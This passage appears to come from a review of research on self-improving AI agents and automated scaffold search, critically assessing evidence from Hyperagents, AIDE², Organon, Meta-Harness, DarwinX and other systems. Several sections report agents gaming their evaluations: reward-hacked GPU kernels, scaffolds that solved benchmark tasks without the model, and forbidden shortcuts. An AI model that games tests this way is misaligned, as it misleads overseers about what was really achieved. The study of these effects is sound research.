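The first and third rows use the same starting agent, models and number of rounds, and every evolved editor did far better than the original editor ever did. This is very close to a swap test, except that the editors may have used different amounts of computation per round. It is good evidence that self-modification produced a better editor, which was useful even on a task that was new to it.

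Some of the evolved editors had begun keeping records of earlier results. One had written a tool that logged every agent's score and calculated whether recent rounds were better than earlier ones. Another kept notes on what had gone wrong. It once noted that accuracy on paper review had fallen to 52% because the latest agent accepted 94% of papers, and it planned stricter grounds for rejection. Records like these help on any task, which would explain why the benefit carried over.

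But all of these runs again started at 0.0 because the output format was wrong. ProofAutoGrader, a human-written grading prompt for a single model call, scores 0.67, higher than any run in the table. So within 50 rounds, the evolved editors raised an agent's score from 0.0 to slightly below ProofAutoGrader's. The original editor, which had a one-sentence instruction, usually failed to do that. Much of the difference between the editors might disappear if the original editor were told to read the results and raise the score.

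A more informative test would give both editors an agent that already answers in the right format. Zhang and colleagues ran half of this test, starting from ProofAutoGrader and using an evolved editor for 200 rounds. The test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. They don't report a matching run with the original editor, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the evolved editor.

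### Better improvers whose gains still shrink

If better editors lead to still better editors, an early advantage should grow. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running DGM-H on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time allowing the editor to change. Runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for runs that started from scratch. The difference is not statistically significant.

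With the editors frozen, the evolved ones had led by about 0.6 after 50 rounds. When the original hyperagent could also rewrite its editor and had 200 rounds, it nearly caught up. Zhang and colleagues reasonably point out that improvements become harder at higher scores, so a small lead may still mean something. But reaching the same plateau sooner is different from accelerating. They say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, because the tasks, models and scoring were fixed.

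*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example, using another of the four swap tests. Its system improves an open-weight model by changing the model's scaffold, training data or weights, and a higher-level agent revises how the system chooses among these changes. Starting from separate copies of the same improved model, the original improver raised the score by 4.9 points and the revised improver raised it by 7.2.

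Over five rounds, however, the gain per round fell from 4.9 to 0.7 points with the original improver and from 7.2 to 1.4 with the revised one. With the revised improver, performance levelled off later and at a higher level. Because the system could also train the model's weights, a frozen model might well have levelled off sooner.

### AIDE²: one research agent rewrites another

AIDE² is a system from Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents. Such an agent receives code and a measurable goal, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model, and tries one change after another to improve the result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks. In the outer loop, an editor rewrites the agent's code and keeps the new version if it gets a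 higher grade.

Every agent has the same fixed budget in dollars for each task, which covers both its model calls and the cost of running its solutions. A higher grade must therefore come from spending the money better. While it works, the agent sees only public scores. When the budget runs out, it hands in one solution, and the grade is the average of the private scores of these solutions on data that the agent never saw:

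g(a) = (1/T) × Σ (private score on task t)

Separating the public and private scores was useful because about a quarter of the rejected agents with a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public scores but not on the private ones. A search that used public scores might have kept them. The private tasks are still selection tasks rather than held-out tasks, because their scores decide which agents are kept.

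The editor in the main run was AIDE-human, a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years and use in production. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the next agent for AIDE-human to edit, but AIDE-human itself never changed. The run can therefore show steady gains in a research agent, but not that an improved agent is a better editor.

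The eight-day run produced 99 proposals. AIDE² accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

### Seven acceptances and what chance would produce

Seven acceptances sound impressive, but a search that keeps every new record will accept some proposals by luck alone. If no proposal is truly better than the starting agent and the scores differ only by independent noise, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Chen and colleagues calculate that 99 useless proposals would on average lead to

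1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 acceptances

The three AIDE² runs accepted an average of 4.3 proposals each. The number expected by chance is slightly below 4.2, because proposals that crashed got no grade. About one run in nine would accept seven or more by chance. The number of acceptances is therefore hardly any evidence of progress.

The timing of the records is more convincing. Lucky records become rare as a run goes on, and chance alone would produce only about 1.5 after step 20, whereas the main run had five. The cut-off at step 20 was chosen after seeing the results, so this comparison shouldn't be given too much weight.

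Much better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the search. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research problems in existing codebases. On WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather-forecasting model, a task unlike any used for selection. The table gives scores with one standard error.

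| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The evolved agents are clearly better than the starting agent on all four measures, but even in this successful run, almost all of the improvement came by step 47. Between steps 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose, while the other three barely changed.

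The comparison with AIDE-human needs some care because Weco develops both the system and the product used as its baseline. AIDE-human did well against six other research agents on FML-Bench, though by small margins. On ALE-Bench it scored slightly below the stripped-down starting agent, so it is not hard to beat there. The large gap on WeatherBench 2 comes from a single task. The evolved agents found the same kind of change in every run, while AIDE-human found a comparable one in at most one of three runs.

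### What changed in the research agent

The starting agent always built on its best solution and put the full history of its work into most of its prompts. The final agent divided its effort among five drafting strategies and regularly developed its best solution under a different strategy. It also replaced the full history with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of runs on two benchmarks. Some of the starting agent's runs had ended early because the prompts no longer fitted into the model's context window. Fixing this problem is valuable, but an agent can make this kind of gain only once, as with the faster file editing in SICA.

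One new rule was meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the runs from the external benchmarks, it changed none of the choices. Because the rule didn't lower scores, selection by score didn't remove it, as with STOP's unused temperature settings.

Part of the reported grade's rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may also come from a change in how one task was scored. The task's scoring script gave no credit if a single test case crashed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, and it doesn't look like cheating. The external benchmarks don't have this scoring problem.

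The scaffold also helped models that the search had not used. On ALE-Bench with a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting scaffold. On MLE-Bench, however, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the real goal. They asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, called kernels, and then used the kernels to train a larger model. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran faster on its own but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. AIDE-human's rate was 39%.

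This is a fall from 21 to 12 of the 38 cases. The fall is probably real, although the difference from AIDE-human is only three cases. The measure doesn't separate deliberate exploitation from legitimate optimisations that don't carry over. Still, the search didn't make the agents worse in this respect, though it easily could have.

### The ignition test

To find out whether an evolved agent is a better editor, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They had the agent from step 47 improve itself in three runs of 50 steps, and had AIDE-human, the editor in the original run, improve the same step-47 agent in another three runs of 50 steps.

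The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved editor and 0.782 with AIDE-human. The evolved editor's runs reached their final level after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human's. Because each editor had only three runs, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say only that the evolved agent was not obviously worse in this role.

The test also sets a high standard, because it compares the evolved agent with a product that took two years to develop. A comparison with the starting agent, which nobody has published, would answer a different and perhaps easier question, whether the five rewrites up to step 47 affected editing ability. The search had selected those rewrites for research ability.

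Both averages are also very close to 0.778, the original run's final grade. This might be a ceiling for Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks, but the runs could equally have got stuck in the same place because they all went through the same step-47 agent and followed the same rule for accepting rewrites.

### Why the answer is so expensive

Luck affects both the agents' grades and the search for better agents. A research agent finds different solutions each time it works on a task, so its grade varies. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small enough to be chance. The outer loop then builds on the agent with the highest grade, which may be partly luck, and one wrong acceptance can send the rest of the run in a worse direction. Grading the final agents again would average out the variation in their grades, but not the variation in the search, which requires repeating the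 whole run.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Let σ be the standard deviation of final grades between runs with the same editor, and let δ be the true difference between two editors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each editor needs about

n = 16 × σ²/δ² runs

Suppose σ is 0.01 and the reference editor raises the grade by 0.03. An editor that is 10% better would raise it by 0.033, so δ is 0.003 and n is about 180. The original run took eight days for 99 proposals, so a 50-step run should take about four days. Running 180 for each of two editors, one after another, would take almost four years.

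With three runs per editor, the same test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.03 or more, so the new editor would have to be twice as good as the old one. A smaller advantage of 10% would still matter if it compounded, because after ten such improvements the editor would be 2.6 times as good as the first. The Hyperagents transfer test gave a clear result with five runs only because the difference between its editors was very large.

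Stricter acceptance rules can help with part of this. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), Chen and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with the incumbent on the same tasks and limiting the chance of a false acceptance over the whole run, however many candidates there are. They report that the share of false acceptances in their experiments fell from as much as 20.7% to zero. Such a rule will also reject small real improvements unless the search runs more tests, and researchers still need to repeat whole runs. Only 20 of the 90 self-improvement studies they audited evaluated two or more runs of the full loop.

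### Organon: stalls that ended after a change of method

Some systems revise their search method while working on a single problem. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Huawei that searches for better programs for a given task, such as packing circles into a square. Between batches of attempts, the agent can rewrite how it chooses parent programs, how it prompts the model to write new ones, which programs it keeps, and how it diagnoses its own problems. The weights of the model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, stay fixed, and each task allows 100 attempts.

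Organon revised itself on all 21 tasks, with a median of 11 revisions per task. It beat three other search systems on each of ten programming-contest problems, with an average score 20.5% above the best of them. Several of its runs stalled for a long time, then began improving again after a revision.

| Task | Length of the stall | What the agent changed before progress resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Third-order autocorrelation, a problem about functions | 41 attempts | Gave the program writers the code of the strongest other programs |
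| Heilbronn problem: placing points in a triangle | 35 attempts | Matched each new program's computing time to its parent's |
| Planning a cleaning route | 20 attempts | Chose parents other than the leading program more often, then combined two programs |
| Packing 26 circles into a square | 17 attempts | Saved the best arrangement as exact numbers |

In the circle-packing case, progress stalled because of a fault in the search, not a limit of the model. Earlier programs had to find the arrangement again each time they ran, and they often failed because their results depended on timing. Once the agent stored the coordinates, later attempts could build on them, and the sum of the radii rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353.

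In other cases, the agent had caused the trouble itself. On one task, it accidentally reversed the rule for keeping programs and kept the five weakest. It later noticed the mistake and restored a discarded program that became an ancestor of the eventual winner.

The timing of the other recoveries is weaker evidence than it appears. With 11 revisions in 100 attempts, or about one every nine, any new record is likely to come soon after a revision. The first revision typically came after only four attempts, so it also means little that at least 70% of the improvement on 14 of the 21 tasks came after that revision.

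Revising the search also didn't always lead to the best result. On circle packing, two of the three rival systems finished slightly ahead of Organon, and on the Heilbronn problem all three did. On a task about the cost of moving data between cloud providers, Organon got its best result on attempt 24, and further revisions didn't improve on it. Based on the agent's own diagnostics, quite different designs appeared to have reached nearly the same main costs, as would be expected if no better result were possible.

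Ahmed and colleagues ran each task only once and caution that a revision may not have caused the progress that followed it. They did not run the same agent with individual revisions switched off, or test whether methods it develops on one task help it with the next, and they leave both to future work.

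## Equal-budget comparisons with repeated attempts

A search that scores many scaffolds also makes many attempts at the same tasks. Agents often fail a task once and solve it the next time, so the search will find some new solutions even if no scaffold is better than the first. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

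An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. If the chance per attempt is zero, it stays at zero however often the agent tries, so repetition can recover failures that come from bad luck but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

An evolved scaffold can also include extra attempts, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. To test whether the scaffold's design contributes anything, researchers have to give the starting agent the same amount of computation and measure how well it performs.

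### Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering

Two of the best-known methods for improving scaffolds reported their main coding results without an equal-budget comparison with repeated attempts. In Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, the editor can read the full records of every earlier scaffold and chooses which one to build on. A typical run scores about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Meta-Harness started from two human-built scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.6, its best scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks and the better of the original two solved 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%.

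Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a scaffold and to report its results. They call this a "discovery problem", in which the aim is to find a scaffold that does well on this particular benchmark, and they argue that splitting such a small and expensive benchmark would have weakened the signal guiding the search. They also checked the code for text copied from the tasks. On text classification, where they kept test data separate, their scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best human-designed one. As a control on text classification, they had the editor write independent variations on the starting scaffold. The best of these scored 44.2% on the search data, against 56.7% for Meta-Harness, their search method. The search clearly beat unguided rewriting, but the control allowed more attempts at writing scaffolds rather than more attempts at answering each question.

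Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the system in which GPT-5.4 predicted the effects of its own edits, started from a scaffold whose only tool was a shell. In ten rounds and about 32 hours, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Lin and colleagues made at least two attempts per task in each round, or at least 20 per task in total. They too used all 89 tasks for both the search and the reported scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, the finished scaffold scored 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two problems in 500. The finished scaffold used 12% fewer tokens.

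A third method, AEVO, has an agent edit the search procedure rather than the next candidate. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 26% relative gain over the best of five other search methods on Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The paper's only baseline without search on these benchmarks is an agent that makes a single attempt.

### Four ways to use five attempts

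Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made the missing comparison. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method began with AHE's starting scaffold and had a budget of five attempts per task:

- In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts with the starting scaffold.
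- In sequential refinement, it also keeps the starting scaffold, but reads a summary of its previous attempt before trying again.
- In scaffold evolution, AHE rewrites one scaffold for all the tasks. The agent attempts every task once per round, for five rounds.
- In per-task adaptation, which the paper calls harness scaling, an editor rewrites a separate scaffold for each task after each attempt.

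In one experiment, none of the methods had access to the benchmark's tests. The model chose among its own parallel attempts, and the other methods used their last attempt or last scaffold. In another, the methods used test results to guide each revision and identify successful attempts. The table gives average percentages over the three models, with two runs of each.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
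|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task adaptation | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, scaffold evolution scored slightly below the starting scaffold. That difference is well within chance, since GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other with the same starting scaffold and a single attempt. The 4-point gain from parallel sampling is more convincing because all three models improved. GPT-5.4 lost 5.6 points under scaffold evolution, or about five tasks, so editing without an outside check may have done some harm.

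### Why pass@1 and pass@5 differ

With tests, the pass@1 figures of 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for scaffold evolution measure different things, so they don't settle which method is better. A true pass@1 score comes from a single attempt and matters to someone who plans to use the scaffold on new work. Pass@5 is the share of tasks that at least one of five attempts solves, which matters to someone who can test every answer and discard the failures.

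Parallel sampling has the same score in both columns because Wang and colleagues used the tests to choose among its five attempts in both cases. A single attempt with the starting scaffold succeeds only about 68% of the time. Most of the 12-point gap therefore comes from having tests to identify a correct answer. When the model chose without the tests, parallel sampling gained 4 points instead of 14.

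The same table includes two fairer comparisons. On single attempts, the evolved scaffold beat the starting one by 2.1 points. With five attempts each, scaffold evolution solved 79.0% of the tasks and parallel sampling solved 82.0%. Nearly all of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, and with GPT-5.4 scaffold evolution was slightly ahead, at 89.3% against 87.1%. For the two stronger models, trying five scaffolds once each solved about as many tasks as trying one scaffold five times, as we would expect if the edits made little difference.

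The editor made sensible changes. It added reminders to produce a result before time ran out, shortened long outputs, and stopped the agent from finishing when a required file was missing. But some hard tasks remained unsolved. Adapting to each task mostly meant recording facts about it, such as which version of a proof assistant to install or the need to back up a damaged database before opening it. These notes turned several failures into passes but are of little use on other tasks.

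### The split into training and test tasks

Wang and colleagues also divided the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks for choosing the final scaffold, and 34 test tasks. On the test tasks, the evolved scaffold scored 1.2 points higher than the original with Claude Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4, and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini. The average was 63.2% for both scaffolds.

They conclude that scaffold evolution tends to overfit severely. The results don't quite support this, because the gain on the search tasks was only 2.1 points. With 34 tasks, three models and two runs, the experiment could easily miss a true gain of 3 or 4 points, so it can't distinguish a small gain that carries over to other tasks from one that doesn't. It does make a gain as large as AHE's published 7.3 points look unlikely under these conditions.

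### Games in which changing the scaffold helped

The same study found the opposite on two sets of games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games whose rules and goals the agent must discover by playing. The score for a level depends on the number of actions the agent needs compared with a person:

min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore gets a quarter of a point for that level. Wang and colleagues started with VISTA, a scaffold built for these games, and allowed 2,000 actions per game. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games.

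| What the agent could change while playing | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VISTA without its memory) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Scores rise by about 80% from the top row to the bottom for both models. With Claude Opus 4.8, the fully editable version beat the fixed one in 19 games, tied in two and lost in four, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

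In one game, repetition wouldn't have been enough because GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols on the screen. When it could change only its memory, it spent more than 1,300 actions on the second level, trying one combination after another, and never solved it. When it could write tools, it made one that read the symbols pixel by pixel and another that matched them after rotation or reflection. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions.

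The comparison is not fully equal, though, because the budget covers moves in the game but not reasoning or tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 used its self-written tools about 130 times per game. Some of the gain may also come from being able to run code on the screen image, an ability that a person could have built into a fixed scaffold.

In the EdgeBench games, the agent writes a program that plays a game such as NetHack. The budget was stricter here because the 12-hour limit included time spent changing the scaffold. Adapting the scaffold raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall. The adapted scaffold scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in six. With GPT-5.4, it was behind on four of the five games after two hours but ended ahead on three,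 so the early changes seem to have taken time to help.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the games and Terminal-Bench to three things: in the games, the agents had more room to improve, faced rules they had not met in training, and received detailed feedback throughout. On Terminal-Bench, a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most tasks the model can solve. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't separate their effects. The game experiments also tested only per-task adaptation, which had already done about as well as repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench. They provide no evidence that a single scaffold evolved on some games would help with others.

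A result on database queries also fits the idea that repetition can't correct a mistake the agent keeps making. In *TTHE*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its scaffold while it worked through batches of questions from the BIRD benchmark. The fixed scaffold scored 12.7%, a vote among ten runs of it scored 16.0%, and the revised scaffolds scored 48.7%. The budgets may not have been equal, because the revising system also ran several editors and a judge. Still, voting over ten runs raised the score so little that most of the failures can't have been bad luck.

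### Was five rounds a fair test?

Wang and colleagues ran AHE with half its original number of rounds and one attempt per task instead of at least two. They also switched off an agent that collects ideas from public coding agents at the start, because it could import solutions already fitted to the benchmark. Switching it off is reasonable for testing what the loop can learn from its own results, but it means they tested a reduced version of AHE. They didn't run Meta-Harness or AEVO.

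In repeat experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 with a budget of ten, the evolved scaffold's pass@1 with tests rose only from 73.0% to 73.6%, and on the held-out tasks it fell slightly below the starting scaffold's. Per-task adaptation solved 94.4% of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 93.1% for sequential refinement and 88.7% for parallel sampling.

Other studies have found mixed results from longer searches. *Evo-Bench* (2026) reports that two models produced better scaffolds as their budget grew from 10 to 20 rounds. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), the method that made the most attempts did not produce the best scaffolds for new tasks. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, ran Meta-Harness twice on hard Terminal-Bench tasks. After the first search, its agent scored 68.2% on a set that included new tasks, compared with 56.8% for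 the starting agent. After a second search on the whole set, its score fell to 59.1%. With their own company's product, which rejects edits that break solved tasks, the score rose from 72.7% to 77.3%.

### Replies and later work

The AHE and Meta-Harness teams don't appear to have published a direct reply. The closest is *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Yoonho Lee, the first author of Meta-Harness. RRSI cites the criticism and accepts that apparent gains can come from fitting the tasks or from extra computation. Its method limits the number of edits per round, rejects edits that refer to particular tasks, and requires a larger gain from a scaffold that uses more tokens.

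On three benchmarks of office work that the search had not used, RRSI raised the average score from 39.7 to 43.6. Its scaffold used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the starting scaffold and 3.82 million for AHE's. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from extra computation. They compare RRSI with the starting scaffold and four other search methods, but not with the starting scaffold allowed 55% more tokens, so how much of the gain comes from the extra computation is unknown.

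Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separated the sources of the gains from Meta-Harness, AHE and a third method, SkillOpt. They gave the starting scaffold as much computation as the evolved one and counted the resulting gain as test-time scaling. They then disabled any shortcuts they found in the evolved scaffold and counted the resulting loss as overfitting. The remaining gain is the most that better design could have contributed.

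In the 21 experiments with a clear gain, extra computation accounted for an average of 14% of the gain and overfitting for 54%. The shares depended heavily on the benchmark, and repeated attempts are a serious confound on some. On CREATE, which rewards a large and varied set of answers, extra computation explained three quarters of AHE's gain. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Meta-Harness wrote scaffolds for two small models, and these scaffolds solved every search task without calling the model. On SWE-bench, most of the gain remained after subtracting both effects, although two of the four Meta-Harness scaffolds did worse than the starting scaffold on new problems.

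### When a search pays for itself

A team pays for a scaffold search once, but it pays for repeated attempts on every new task. Suppose that the search uses S attempts, that the evolved scaffold costs r times as much per task as the starting one, and that the alternative is to make an average of k attempts per task with the starting scaffold. If both solve the same share of tasks and the edits themselves cost nothing, they break even after N tasks, where

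S + rN = kN, so N = S / (k − r)

The following figures are illustrative. Wang and colleagues' search used 5 × 89 = 445 attempts. The table sets r to 1, 1.55 and 2.45. The last two values are the token ratios for RRSI and AHE on Xia and colleagues' office tasks. If tests are available, the agent can stop as soon as an attempt passes. About 68% of tasks then need one attempt and the rest need at most five, so the average is at most 2.3.

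| Cost of the evolved scaffold per task | Break-even against five attempts on every task | Break-even against stopping at the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the starting scaffold | about 110 tasks | about 340 tasks |
| 1.55 times as much | about 130 tasks | about 590 tasks |
| 2.45 times as much | about 175 tasks | never |

A search as long as AHE's original run, with at least 1,780 attempts, would need at least four times as many tasks to break even. The calculation also favours the evolved scaffold by assuming that it solves as many tasks as repeated attempts do, which it did not on Terminal-Bench. A company that runs its agent thousands of times a day would pass most of these break-even points within about a day, so the number of attempts used in the search matters much less to it than whether the evolved scaffold is any better on tasks that were not part of the search.

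## Tests on unseen tasks

A search for better scaffolds repeatedly uses the same selection tasks, both to decide which agents to keep and to show the editor what went wrong, so some of the gain may exist only on those tasks. Wang and colleagues found no average gain on 34 Terminal-Bench tasks that the search had not used. The reported gains on unseen tasks in other experiments were 5, 15 and almost 50 points.

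### How a scaffold comes to fit its selection tasks

The measured effect of an edit has three parts: a general effect that would appear on any similar task, an effect specific to the selection tasks, and luck. Suppose each averages zero, with standard deviations of 2, 4 and 4 points. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4² + 4²) = 6 points, and the best of ten edits appears to gain 1.54 standard deviations, or about 9 points. On average, only 2²/6², or 11%, of this gain is general, so the edit gains about 1 point on new tasks.

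Running the winner again on the selection tasks would remove the luck from its score but not the gain specific to those tasks, so the agent would still appear to have improved by about 5 points. Four such rounds would add about 20 points on the selection tasks and 4 on new ones, and only a test on held-out tasks would show this gap.

Luck alone can greatly raise the score of an agent selected for its performance. In *HarnessBank*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) on programming problems and kept the best agent from 15 generations. That agent had solved 73.3% of 15 selection tasks, with one attempt at each, but it solved 53.3% when they tested it again.

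### DarwinX: a perfect selection score

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, describe a search by Salesforce that tries to stop edits from breaking solved tasks. If Δₜ is the change in the solve rate on task t from parent to child, a child needs

Σ Δₜ > 0 and Σ max(0, −Δₜ) ≤ δ

A child agent must gain overall and lose no more than a small amount δ on the tasks that got worse. The search tests promising children again before building on them. It also keeps weaker agents in an archive, in case one of them can solve a task that the others can't.

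On TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks, the search used 94 tasks and left 41 for the final test. With Claude Opus 4.8, the search's selection score rose 49.5 points, from 0.505 to 1.000. On the held-out tasks, the gain was only 7.3 points, from 25 of 41 solved by the starting agent (61.0%) to 28 by the final agent (68.3%).

Zhang and colleagues treat the 31.7-point gap between the two final scores as overfitting. Much of it probably is, but the selection score comes from subsets of the 94 tasks that change during the run, so a perfect score doesn't mean the agent could solve all 94. The held-out gain is also uncertain, because a difference of three tasks or more would arise by chance about 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 also gained three tasks, although its starting agent lost two more tasks to infrastructure errors than its final agent did.

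The final scaffold merges four specialists, agents that had each become good at different tasks. The specialists solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the held-out tasks, and the merged scaffold solved 28. Zhang and colleagues call this direct evidence for keeping an archive, but a lead of one task over the best specialist is weak evidence. In their web-browsing experiment, the search tried several merges and rejected them all, and the whole gain came from a single lineage.

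That browsing experiment produced a much larger gain. The search used 300 invented tasks in ten web applications, and the test used 1,260 real tasks in the same applications. With GPT-5.5, the score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, even after Zhang and colleagues counted successes that used a forbidden shortcut as failures. A gain of 49.5 points can't be luck, but most of it only brought the agent level with a tool that people had already built. The starting agent was a coding agent that had only just been given a browser, and Browser Use, an existing scaffold, scores 86.1% with the same model.

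### Lessons from failures that don't carry over

An October 2026 study, *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, examines how the editor performs with almost no selection. It covers three ways for a frozen model to store what it learns. ReasoningBank adds to a memory, SkillOpt revises a written guide, and Evo-Harness edits the scaffold, though it mostly changes the guidance the scaffold gives the model rather than the scaffold's code.

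The experiments used ten models and four environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), customer service (τ²-Bench-Verified), websites (WebArena-Verified) and online shopping (WebShop). Each model first attempted the tasks three times with nothing stored. Only tasks it failed all three times went into its training sequence, which had up to 200 tasks. The model worked through this sequence and learned only from its failures, without seeing scores or correct answers. After each update, it tried the failed task again. At intervals, the researchers froze what the model had stored and tested the model on held-out tasks.

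The table gives some of the held-out scores on the websites and in the shop, in per cent.

| What the agent edits | Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Reddit site | Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Memory | Reddit site | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| Memory | Shop administration site | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Skills | WebShop | GLM-5.1 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Skills | WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 32.2 |
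| Scaffold | WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 23.8 |

Most held-out scores stayed about the same or fell, though a few rose. The Reddit test has only 27 tasks, so the drop in the second row is two tasks. When the researchers added experience by extending the household sequence to 800 failed tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's score with Evo-Harness fell further and Qwen3.5-4B's score with SkillOpt levelled off.

The agents repaired some of the original failures, at rates of 3.5% to 15.4% on the websites, but even these repairs may be partly luck. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 73% chance of failing it three times in a row, which puts the task in the sequence, and the agent may later solve it without having improved.

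Many of the stored lessons were wrong. In one household task, the agent had to find a statue and look at it under a desk lamp. It searched all ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. It then recorded the exhaustive search as a successful strategy. Three annotators reviewed Qwen3.5-27B's updates on household tasks and customer service and found that the model had identified the wrong cause in 39% to 53% of them, depending on the setting.

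When the researchers removed the wrong lessons and kept only those that people had checked, the agents repaired slightly more of the original failures in all five settings. In four of the five, however, the final held-out score was no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons were often tied to particular steps of the original task.

Learning from successful attempts worked better than learning from failures, even when the agent could see the official verdict on each failure. Task difficulty confounds this comparison, because the successful attempts came from much easier tasks, which the model had solved three times out of three.

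### Sixteen lineages on the same tests

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests scaffold searches more directly. It runs four methods with GPT-5.4: Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), HyperAgents, GEPA and A-Evolve. The first two focus on the agent's engineering, and the last two on turning feedback into reusable guidance. Each method worked on two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenAI's Codex, with two benchmarks for each, which makes 16 lineages. The methods could edit mini-SWE-agent's source code, but only Codex's prompts, skills, settings and outer control.

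The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2 and τ³-Banking, a set of 97 customer-service tasks. On each, the search used 50 training tasks and about 20 validation tasks, which left 20 test tasks on Terminal-Bench 2 and 27 on τ³-Banking. Wang and colleagues ran every task eight times.

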